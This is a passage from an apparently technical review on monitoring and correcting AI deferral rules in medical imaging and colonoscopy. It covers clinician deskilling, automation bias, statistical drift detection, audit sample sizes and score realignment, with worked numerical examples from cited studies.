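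Four Polish centres introduced the AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the system was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

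| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 points in examinations without AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The usual explanation is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine has been doing part of the work.

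The third row of the table makes this explanation less certain. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average, so if patients and doctors had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 36%. Instead, it was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Something had reduced detection both with and without AI. The three percentages are compatible with either a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for or a group of patients with fewer adenomas to find.

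The mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder, but they could adjust only for what the records contained, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

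Some of the drop may also be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, who started higher, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male endoscopists. A group whose first result is high partly by luck will tend to do worse the next time, with or without AI. Other results changed little, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

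A before-and-after comparison mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. Different starting dates can help separate these effects, as they did when Scottish mammography machines were upgraded at different times. The four Polish centres also started on different dates, but all within three weeks, and the suspension of screening then affected them all at once. Randomly assigning some endoscopists to start several months later would have provided a comparison group that worked through the same winter and saw similar patients.

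*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and described it as an early signal. The study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's share changed significantly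 between the first phase and the last.

This result is compatible with the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Among the less experienced doctors, a year and a half of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once AI use stops.

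Neither trial involved a deferral rule, which would change the practice clinicians get. The endoscopists examined every patient while a machine marked suspicious spots. A radiologist working with a deferral rule stops reading the exams the model keeps and can read the rest without such help. The radiologist therefore loses practice on easy exams but keeps practicing on difficult ones, possibly more than before. If skill on easy exams declines as a result, the decline will matter when a failure like the one in Aberdeen sends those exams back to the radiologist.

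A large loss of skill could reverse the comparison between clinician and model on which a deferral rule depends. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. The same proportional fall would take the German radiologists' sensitivity from 87.2% to about 69%, well below the 84.6% that the model in that study reached alone. There is no evidence that mammography readers would lose this much, but a rule fitted before deployment cannot allow for any loss.

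The choice of training data can also cause the opposite error. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group, who also worked with AI on other days, had become worse without it. A deferral rule fitted to readings from such a group would underestimate the accuracy of clinicians who have never used AI and leave too many cases to the model.

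### Accepting and rejecting the model's suggestions

In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish two effects that people tend to confuse. Automation bias is a momentary error in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion. Skill reallocation happens over a longer time, as clinicians get less practice at tasks a machine does reliably and turn their attention to others. Van de Sande and colleagues do not consider reallocation harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the machine is absent or misleading.

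The remedy under a deferral rule depends on why radiologists have become less accurate. If they are accepting the model's wrong suggestions, the hospital can hide the model's output on deferred exams, and their accuracy should recover at once. If they have lost practice, hiding the output won't help, and they need regular work without the AI.

Experimental evidence supports both kinds of change in behaviour. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected support from AI. Finlayson and colleagues cite an older mammography detection system that lowered radiologists' sensitivity because they relied on it too much.

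The senior readers in Aberdeen, by contrast, dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 exams that Mia had flagged and routine reading had cleared. In more than half of the dismissed cases, they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms. Most decisions took 30 seconds or less, and 3 of the 11 extra cancers were found in these quick reviews. Four of the 11 were in women whose exams had already gone to arbitration in routine reading, so Mia's flag led to a different decision on exams that readers had already discussed.

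These readers had good reason to doubt Mia, because at least two colleagues had already cleared each exam. A radiologist who receives a deferred exam with the model's opinion attached has no colleagues' readings to weigh against it and may be more inclined to agree with the model. It is also too early to tell whether the Aberdeen readers dismissed too much. Some of the 1,290 women may have had cancers that would surface later, and the three-year follow-up was not yet available when de Vries and colleagues published.

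Automation bias reduces what a hospital gains from deferral. Suppose the model would be wrong on 20 of 100 deferred exams, and radiologists reading without its output would get 12 of those 20 right. If they see the output and follow it on half of those 12, they correct only 6. A rule fitted to unaided readings would overestimate the number of corrections by a factor of two.

Refitting the rule to the new records would make it defer less, because the radiologists in those records seldom improve on the model. The records are accurate, but those radiologists had seen the model's answer. Hiding the output on deferred exams might restore the other six corrections. Because radiologists always saw the output in the existing records, a hospital would have to hide it on a random sample of deferred exams and compare the results to find out.

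## Detecting change: tests of monitoring methods

A hospital can monitor five things about a deferral rule: the inputs, the model's scores, the coverage, clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases, and the outcomes of cases the model handled alone. Any of these can change while the rule remains the best one, or look normal while the rule fails.

| What the hospital watches | A false alarm | A missed change |
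|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More young women attend, but the rule still routes each kind of exam correctly | Pathologists reclassify a lesion that looks the same as before |
| Model scores | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, and the scores rise as they should | Scores rise on one machine and fall on another, so the average stays the same |
| Coverage | More difficult cases arrive, and the rule rightly defers more of them | The rule defers as many cases as before, but the wrong ones |
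| Clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases | The rule sends harder cases, so equally skilled clinicians make more mistakes | Clinicians become better than the model on cases the rule never sends them |
| Outcomes of cases the model handled alone | Doctors follow up cleared patients more thoroughly and find misses that always occurred | The model misses more disease, but nobody checks the patients it cleared |

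Coverage is the easiest measure to record because it needs no diagnoses, but it can stay constant through a serious failure. Suppose a rule defers 400 of every 1,000 mammograms, including 9 of the 10 that show cancer. A software upgrade then raises the scores on one machine while an ageing detector lowers them on another. The rule still defers 400 exams, so coverage stays at 60%, but many of the deferred exams now come from healthy women examined on the upgraded machine, and only 6 of the 10 cancers are deferred.

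Researchers have tested monitoring methods mainly on prediction models. Mou and colleagues did test a deferral rule under clinician drift, but their system adjusts its deferrals without alerting anyone that the clinician has changed.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures how easily chance could explain the difference between two sets of data, such as last year's X-rays and this month's. Because an X-ray has so many pixels, a neural network first reduces each image to a few hundred numbers. One common measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), relies on a function that scores how similar two images are:

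MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, an old image is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test shows how large a result chance could produce. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the test step by step. The analyst pools all the images, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the measure. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%. The test assumes that the images within each period are independent, which is not quite true when the same patients return.

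Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied this test to 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model predicted 14 findings, and the study had no deferral rule. The researchers ran the test on the images, on the model's outputs, and on both together. To look for the effect of COVID-19, they compared 500 images from each of two periods about a month apart, then repeated the comparison at successively later dates.

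The combined test detected the first wave of COVID-19 and later its end, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed fairly stable, so monitoring performance alone would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists. The stable AUC may mean that the model still worked, so the detected change does not show that it had become unsafe. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the model was missing it.

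The researchers also created artificial shifts by replacing part of the new set with patients of one type. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined test detected a shift when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the new set, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. For an increase in men, the p-value fell below 5% only when the extra men made up 40% of the new set. With 500 images it never fell below 10%. A department that takes 50 chest X-rays a day needs 80 days to collect 4,000, and by then a shift may already have affected many patients.

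Performance measures for individual findings changed more than the averages, which changed by less than 3% in one comparison. A hospital could track each finding separately, but Kore and colleagues found the individual measures very noisy.

An alarm about a shift in inputs is a reason for a hospital to check outcomes, but not yet to change its deferral rule, because covariate shift alone does not necessarily make the rule wrong. Input tests also cannot detect clinician drift, because a radiologist's fatigue, for example, does not change the images.

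### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to tell real changes in a process from random variation. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a value falls more than three standard deviations from its usual level. Suppose a clinic has 200 cases a week and normally defers 30% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly share is 3.2 percentage points, so the chart raises an alarm above about 40%. If the true share rises to 35%, the chart takes about 12 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

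A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such a small, lasting change sooner because it adds up evidence from week to week. Each week, the clinic takes the excess over 30%, measured in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With the usual alarm limit of 5, the same rise to 35% triggers an alarm after about six weeks. An exponentially weighted moving average chart gives recent weeks more weight than old ones and suits slow drift. All three charts need a stable and well-measured baseline, which may not exist for a seasonal disease.

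A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for changes in the mix of patients. For each patient, it starts from the expected probability p of a positive result and adds

ln 2 · y − ln(1 + p)

where y is 1 for a positive result and 0 otherwise. This is the weight of evidence that the odds of a positive result have doubled. If p is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

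In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used this method in a simulated deployment at two NHS trusts. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. FAMOS is federated, so each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. It monitors the products' inputs and outputs and the agreement between readers and AI, but has no deferral rule.

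For the inputs, FAMOS reduced each image to 27 numbers and measured its distance from the average with a statistic called Hotelling's T². It flagged 78 of the 898 images as outliers, and 90% of these had real problems, most often poor positioning. The researchers set the threshold from the same images, slightly above the level that 10% of them exceed, so the method would have flagged a similar share of any collection. We can therefore learn little about drift from the number flagged. The method can pick out poor images, but to detect a change over time, a hospital would have to set the threshold using images from an earlier period.

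Luis and colleagues monitored the outputs with risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which accounted for age and sex and were designed to detect a doubling or halving in the odds of each finding. They set each alarm limit by simulation so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Four charts raised an alarm. One product reported too many opacities of one type and too few of two aortic findings, and the other reported too many masses in the middle of the chest. The vendors did not update either product during the study.

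The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for running many charts. If each product reported 20 findings, two charts per finding would make 80 charts, which would produce four false alarms on average by chance alone.

Four readers at each site also reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's output. Among the experienced radiographers at one site, agreement with the AI began at about 72% and did not rise. Among the senior radiology trainees at the other, it rose from about 70% to 83% according to the fitted model. No reader's CUSUM crossed its limit. Growing agreement may mean that readers have learned when the AI is right or that they have stopped checking it, and the two cannot be distinguished without true diagnoses.

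A hospital with a deferral rule could chart agreement on deferred cases in the same way, but the results would be just as ambiguous. The FAMOS researchers also lost the input and output results for their second site because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and they extracted the data too late.

### Adaptive windows and calibration

The usual level of a signal may itself be out of date, and a fixed comparison period then gives misleading alarms. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values whose length depends on the data. After each new value, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it signals a change and discards the older part. One version of the limit is

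limit = √( ln(4n/δ) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 )

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.

This method is well suited to monitoring calibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients over nine years but lost calibration. A hospital could take patients with a predicted risk of about 30% and record 1 for each who develops the condition and 0 for each who does not. If the model is calibrated, the average of these values stays near 0.3.

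With 500 patients on each side of a split and δ at 5%, the averages must differ by 15 percentage points before ADWIN signals a change. With 2,000 on each side, they must differ by 8. These thresholds are conservative because they hold for any independent values between 0 and 1, and versions that use the variance of the data can have lower ones. The larger obstacle is that every value is an outcome, so ADWIN works only if outcomes arrive soon and the hospital checks them regardless of how the rule routed the patient.

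### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, a hospital can estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a calibrated model is 90% confident on average, about 90% of its answers should be right. Sensitivity can be estimated the same way. Suppose a model clears 900 exams with an average predicted cancer risk of 1% and flags 100 with an average predicted risk of 40%. It should have missed 9 cancers and found 40, which makes its sensitivity about 82%.

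Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the scores on past cases with known diagnoses. A common adjustment divides the network's raw outputs by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) argue that a single temperature can make the scores match overall accuracy while worsening the estimates for rare diseases. Their tool, MOVAL, uses a separate adjustment for each diagnosis and combines several measures of confidence. They tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks, including medical images acquired under changed conditions, but did not test it with a deferral rule. On real-world classification, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods.

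These estimates depend on the model staying calibrated on the new patients. If a new scanner makes the model underestimate risk by half, the 900 cleared exams contain 18 cancers, but the estimate is still 9. Concept drift causes the same problem because the model gives an image the same score even when the cancer risk associated with that image has changed.

A deferral rule based on confidence makes this weakness worse. The rule misses the mistakes that the model makes with confidence, and the estimate counts those same answers as almost certainly right. A hospital would then be using the same scores to decide which cases to defer and to check whether those decisions were good.

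Importance weighting estimates a model's current accuracy by reweighting past cases with known outcomes, without using the model's confidence. If women with dense breasts rise from 40% to 60% of those screened, each past exam of a dense breast gets a weight of 1.5 and each other exam a weight of 2/3. If the model is right on 80% of dense breasts and 90% of the others, its estimated accuracy falls from 86% to 84%. The method assumes that the relationship between input and outcome has not changed, so it can measure the effect of covariate shift but not of concept drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to performance estimation generally.

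Past outcomes may also come from an unusual group of patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied four laboratory results in American intensive care data, where a result was recorded only if a clinician ordered the test. The patients also differed between hospitals. Correcting for only one of these problems, or naively combining the usual corrections, could give a misleading estimate of performance at the new hospital. The true results for untested patients were unknown, so the comparison relies on estimates and simulations.

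### Re-testing an updated model on the same exams

When a vendor updates a model, the simplest check is to run the old and new versions on exams with known diagnoses. British breast screening already has such exams in PERFORMS, a quality scheme in which radiologists read test sets of difficult mammograms. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* describes an early use of the scheme to test the commercial model Lunit INSIGHT MMG in 2023.

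Researchers later ran two successive versions of that model on ten PERFORMS sets containing 600 cases. More than 1,200 human readers had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

| | Older version | Newer version | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 | not compared here |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| Sensitivity | not significantly different from the newer version | 88.7% | 83.2% |

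The difference in AUC between the versions was not statistically significant. The study produces a result within days instead of years because pathologists have already confirmed the diagnoses. It tested only the model, but the same data could be used to test a deferral rule. Since every exam also has a human reading, a hospital could apply the rule under each version and check whether it still sends exams to the better decision-maker.

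A fixed test set can reveal changes only in the model. It would have given the same result before and after the Scottish mammography machines were upgraded. Like the Swedish rereading study, the test sets contain far more cancers than routine screening, so a deferral rule chosen on the human readings could underestimate radiologists' specificity in the clinic.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit checks the true diagnosis in a sample of the cases the model cleared alone. Suppose the model normally misses disease in 0.5% of these cases and the hospital wants to know if the rate doubles to 1.0%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. The standard formula gives

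n = ( 1.645 · √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.842 · √(0.01 × 0.99) )² / 0.005² ≈ 1,600

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. At 20 audited cases a week, the audit takes 80 weeks. If the model clears 500 patients a week, it misses about 200 more cases of disease in that time than it would have at the old rate.

Among 1,600 audited cases, the hospital should find about 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so it raises an alarm at 13 or more. Because misses come in whole numbers, the hospital can't set the chance of a false alarm to exactly 5%, and at this limit it is about 6%. Raising the limit to 14 brings it below 5% but cuts the chance of detecting the change to about 73%.

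This calculation is optimistic because it treats the old rate as known and assumes that the audit finds every miss. A hospital that must estimate the old rate from an earlier audit needs about 3,700 cases from before the change and 3,700 from after it. If the auditors find only 80% of the misses, the measured rate rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, which takes about 2,000 cases to detect.

A smaller audit that raises no alarm is weak evidence of safety. With 200 cases, the hospital would have to set the alarm threshold at 4 misses to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, and at the doubled rate it would reach that threshold only 14% of the time.

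A hospital can audit fewer cases by sampling more heavily from the exams most likely to contain misses. Suppose that a fifth of the cleared exams score just below the deferral threshold and that these contain four fifths of the misses. If the hospital draws half of its audit from this group and half from the rest, it needs roughly 1,000 cases instead of 1,600. It must then count each exam near the threshold 0.4 times and each of the others 1.6 times, because exams near the threshold make up half of the audit but only a fifth of the cleared exams.

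An audit restricted to exams near the threshold would need even fewer exams, but it could not detect misses on which the model is confident. In the mixed audit, the number needed rises only to about 1,300 if the entire increase occurs among the confident cases. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) provides a theory for such samples, in which cases have different but known chances of selection. It also covers samples in which the analyst has to estimate those chances, as when people with better access to healthcare are more likely to have a confirmed diagnosis.

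Audits with fixed quotas can give the wrong error rate when the patient population changes. In an example from Kore and colleagues, recalculated here, a hospital audits 90 alerts for men and 10 for women to match its population. It finds 7 wrong alerts for men and 2 for women, or 9% overall. If the population becomes 90% women, about 19% of alerts are wrong, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9%. An alarm for changes in the inputs would help by prompting the auditors to draw a new sample.

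### Testing every week

Few hospitals would wait 80 weeks before looking at the results, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs an independent test each week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should have error rates known in advance. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Their proposal treats a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses. For performance, the hospital first chooses the largest drop it can tolerate, τ, and raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that

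performance before − performance now > τ

Without this margin, a large hospital would react to trivial changes. With 100,000 checked cases in each period, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.7% is statistically significant. The margin creates a difficulty for small hospitals, however, because the model keeps running until there is evidence of harm, and a hospital with few checked cases may never have enough. Such a hospital could instead keep using the model only if it has evidence that any drop is smaller than τ.

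Dolin and colleagues recommend two kinds of method for repeated testing. Online control of the false discovery rate limits the expected share of alarms that are false, even when a hospital monitors many findings and groups of patients at once. Each test uses part of an error budget, and each alarm adds to it. E-values are measures of evidence that remain valid however often the hospital checks the data.

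An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that something has changed. In the audit example, the hospital starts with 1, doubles it for each missed case of disease, and multiplies it by 0.995 for each case the model cleared correctly. If the miss rate is still 0.5%, these bets are fair and the winnings average 1. The chance that the winnings ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the hospital can check them after every case and raise an alarm if they reach 20.

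If the miss rate is 1% from the start, the total reaches 20 after about 1,700 cases on average, close to the single test's 1,600. If the rate is 2%, it takes only about 360 cases, or 18 weeks at 20 cases a week. A change after a long quiet period takes longer to detect because the total has shrunk in the meantime. A CUSUM solves this by restarting the total whenever it falls below its initial level, but it will then eventually raise a false alarm, and the hospital can only choose how rare false alarms are.

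Dolin and colleagues also consider alternatives. Continual learning would update the model with each batch of data, but it needs frequent diagnoses and leaves no fixed version for regulators to examine. Bayesian change detection gives a probability that a change has occurred but depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Monitoring based on conformal prediction needs few assumptions about the data, but it tends to signal a problem only after performance has dropped and does not identify the cause. Dolin and colleagues argue for their own proposal but do not test it on hospital data, and the predictive models they address have no deferral rule.

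### Outcomes that arrive late

Larsen and colleagues counted interval cancers that surfaced up to two years after screening. If a hospital audits its cleared cases by waiting for such cancers, it adds that delay to the time needed to collect the sample. An audit of 1,600 cases at 20 a week would then take about three and a half years.

The diagnoses that arrive in the meantime describe an earlier period. Wang and You (2026), in *DT-GOL*, use the term "blind adaptation zone" for the time between a change and the first labels that reflect it. During this time, detectors that rely on prompt labels cannot find the change, and a model that keeps updating learns from outdated cases. Their method infers provisional labels for recent cases from their position among cases with known labels. They tested it on general data streams, not in a clinic. If pathologists reclassify a lesion, recent images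 still resemble the old ones, so the provisional labels would also be wrong.

A hospital can shorten the delay by having expert radiologists re-read the audited exams immediately. They will miss tumours that are not visible on the image, but a large enough audit would show a sudden rise in missed visible tumours within weeks.

### When the model changes the outcomes

When a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, one response is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment. These patients mostly had low predicted risks, and the mix of patients shifts as clinicians' trust in the model changes. Overall measures such as the AUC can therefore change even if the model has not.

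Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose monitoring calibration instead. The hospital checks how many untreated patients with the same predicted risk have the outcome. This works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, treatment decisions are unrelated to what would happen without treatment.

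The other assumption allows clinicians to use information the model lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians recognise and treat many of the sickest, so only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the rate among untreated patients rises to 28% and the bias is still 10 points, the risk for all patients with this score has risen to 38%. But if clinicians notice that something is wrong and begin to treat more of the sickest patients, the rate among untreated patients could stay at 20% even though the overall risk has risen.

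The method is a CUSUM whose alarm limits spread a chosen false-alarm rate over the monitoring period. For example, a hospital that accepts a 10% rate over a year could allot 2.5 percentage points to each quarter. The limits also account for uncertainty about the model's initial performance. In simulations with a 10% target, the false-alarm rate was too high when few initial cases were available and approached the target as the number of initial cases grew.

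Clinicians' trust in the model sometimes delayed detection. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. Alarms came much later when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated, but the delay did not grow when the change affected low-risk patients equally. In a separate test, clinicians changed their treatment decisions at the same time as the risk changed, and the chance of detection fell by 30%.

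Retraining the model also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later than with a fixed model. After a small change, fewer than half the runs produced an alarm, often because the model had already recovered its calibration. Feng and colleagues applied the method to records of nausea after surgery. The fixed model triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed calibrated.

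None of these tests included a deferral rule, but a rule that sends every patient above a risk threshold to a clinician for treatment resembles the simulation with too much trust in the model. Clinicians treat almost all high-risk patients, so the hospital can check the model's calibration only below the threshold. Feng and colleagues suggest withholding the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical.

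The choice of monitoring procedure matters even when the model and patients are the same. Pirracchio and Xia (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six procedures, each pairing one of three criteria with one of two data sources, and found that their performance differed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists another method, CB-PDD, which is intended to determine whether the model or an outside event caused a change in the data.

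### Clinicians' readings of cases the model kept

An audit of outcomes shows whether the model has become worse on the cases it keeps, but not how clinicians would have done on them. If clinicians read a random sample of these cases without seeing the model's output, auditors can check both the clinicians' answers and the model's against the true diagnoses.

Suppose the model's accuracy on a group of kept cases has fallen to 80%, while clinicians would be right on 85%. If the model's and the clinicians' mistakes are independent, exactly one of the two is right on 29% of the cases, and only those cases count toward the comparison. With the same error rates as in the audit above, the hospital needs about 700 cases in total to show that the clinicians are better. At 20 cases a week, that takes 35 weeks.

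The sampled exams should enter the clinicians' ordinary reading lists unmarked. Radiologists may read an exam less carefully if they know the model has already cleared it, and a separate list of nearly normal exams would give them a different mix from the one they usually read.

The true diagnosis is needed even when the clinician and the model agree. In the example, both are wrong on 3% of the cases, so a hospital that assumed they were right whenever they agreed would overestimate the accuracy of each.

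## Correcting the rule: tests of recalibration, refitting and retraining

Once a hospital knows that a deferral rule is failing, it can respond with anything from a new threshold to a new model. The table lists the remedies in order of how much they change.

| Remedy | What it can repair | Data it needs | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more or all cases to clinicians | Failures of the model, where clinicians are more accurate | None | Workload, fatigue, and accuracy where the model is better |
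| Move the deferral thresholds | A general rise or fall in scores, or a new limit on workload | Recent scores, and outcomes to check the result | The number and mix of deferred cases |
| Recalibrate the scores | A new scanner or a new prevalence | Recent scores for a new scanner, outcomes for most other changes | Calibration, if the hospital has misjudged the cause |
| Refit the rule and keep the model | Clinician drift, or a change in where the model is weak | Scores, clinicians' answers and diagnoses for the same cases | Routing, if the records are few or one-sided |
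| Retrain the model | Loss of ranking, or concept drift | Many recent cases with correct labels | Accuracy on older kinds of case or some patient groups, and the fit between model and rule |

The smaller remedies are often enough. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of ways to keep clinical prediction models accurate over time. Calibration deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it. Ranking deteriorated in only 3 of the 12 that measured it, and those three used data from the same Boston hospital. In general, every type of remedy preserved calibration, but not all preserved ranking. None of the studies examined deferral rules.

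### Sending cases to clinicians

Sending every case to clinicians requires no data and takes effect at once, but it needs more staff. A British screening programme that switched off CoDoC, for example, would need three times as many clinician readings.

Switching to clinicians for every case can also lower accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, and all five did better than the radiologists. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%, compared with 91.9% and 67.9% for one of the systems. If the radiologists read every X-ray instead of that system, they would miss 25 more of every 1,000 people with tuberculosis and order 55 more unnecessary laboratory tests per 1,000 people without it. The system could therefore lose some accuracy to drift and still be the better choice. If the clinicians,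 rather than the system, have become less accurate, sending them more cases makes the problem worse.

A hospital that knows the source of a problem can limit the extra work for radiologists. Suppose a hospital has five mammography machines that each take a fifth of the exams, and its rule normally defers 12% of them. If one machine receives a software upgrade, the hospital can send all of that machine's exams to radiologists until it has new thresholds. This raises the share of deferred exams to about 30%, compared with 100% if the hospital deferred exams from every machine.

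### Moving thresholds and realigning scores

A new threshold can correct a change that moves all the scores in the same direction, as the vendor's separate thresholds did after the Scottish upgrades. Hospitals normally need exams with known diagnoses to choose the threshold. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents unsupervised prediction alignment, a method that needs only recent scores.

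The method compares scores from the new scanner with a reference set of scores from the old one. It replaces each new score with the reference score of the same rank:

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹( F_new(score) )

F_new gives the share of recent scores below a given score, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the reference score with that share below it. Suppose 95% of recent scores on the new scanner are below 0.40, and 95% of reference scores are below 0.25. The method then changes 0.40 to 0.25, so the hospital can keep its old thresholds.

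Roschewitz and colleagues trained a mammography model on exams from Hologic machines and set its threshold where sensitivity equaled specificity on those exams. They then tested it on exams from three other manufacturers' machines. The model still ranked exams well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted for all three manufacturers, and alignment largely restored that balance.

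The correction raised Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, from 0.30 to 0.65 on IMS Giotto machines. It hardly changed the index on Siemens and GE machines, because the old threshold had gained about as much on one measure as it lost on the other. A deferral rule would still need the correction on those machines, since the shift would change how many exams the rule sends to radiologists.

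As few as 250 exams from the new scanner were enough. The researchers also simulated a clinic with 250 exams a week that aligned each scanner separately, using its exams from the previous two weeks. The method kept sensitivity and specificity balanced while a new scanner gradually replaced an old one, and while a second scanner joined the first. When the researchers sharpened every image to imitate a software update, the balance shifted suddenly and then recovered quickly. Recovery cannot be immediate, because in the first week after an update the method still relies entirely on images taken before the update.

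For a rule with one threshold, aligning the scores leads to the same decisions as moving the threshold. But alignment keeps the old meaning of the scores, which helps if the rule has several thresholds or clinicians see the scores. In one comparison, the average calibration error was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on the new scanner before alignment and 0.14 after it. Alignment thus restores the model's earlier calibration, which may not have been good.

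Alignment assumes that prevalence has stayed about the same, and can do harm if it hasn't. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 13.5% of all patients. If the share with pneumonia rises to 20% in winter, the model should flag 22%. Alignment would lower the scores until the model again flagged 13.5%. Of every 100 patients, 20 would have pneumonia, and at least 6.5 of those 20 would go unflagged instead of 2. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can investigate.

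Alignment keeps the share of cases above each threshold constant, so a hospital can no longer use coverage to detect a change and must also monitor the original scores. Alignment also does not account for changes in clinicians' accuracy. If a new scanner produces clearer images that make radiologists more accurate, the deferral rule's old thresholds may leave too many cases to the model even after alignment.

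When outcomes are available, a hospital can recalibrate in a more direct way:

new log-odds = a + b · old log-odds

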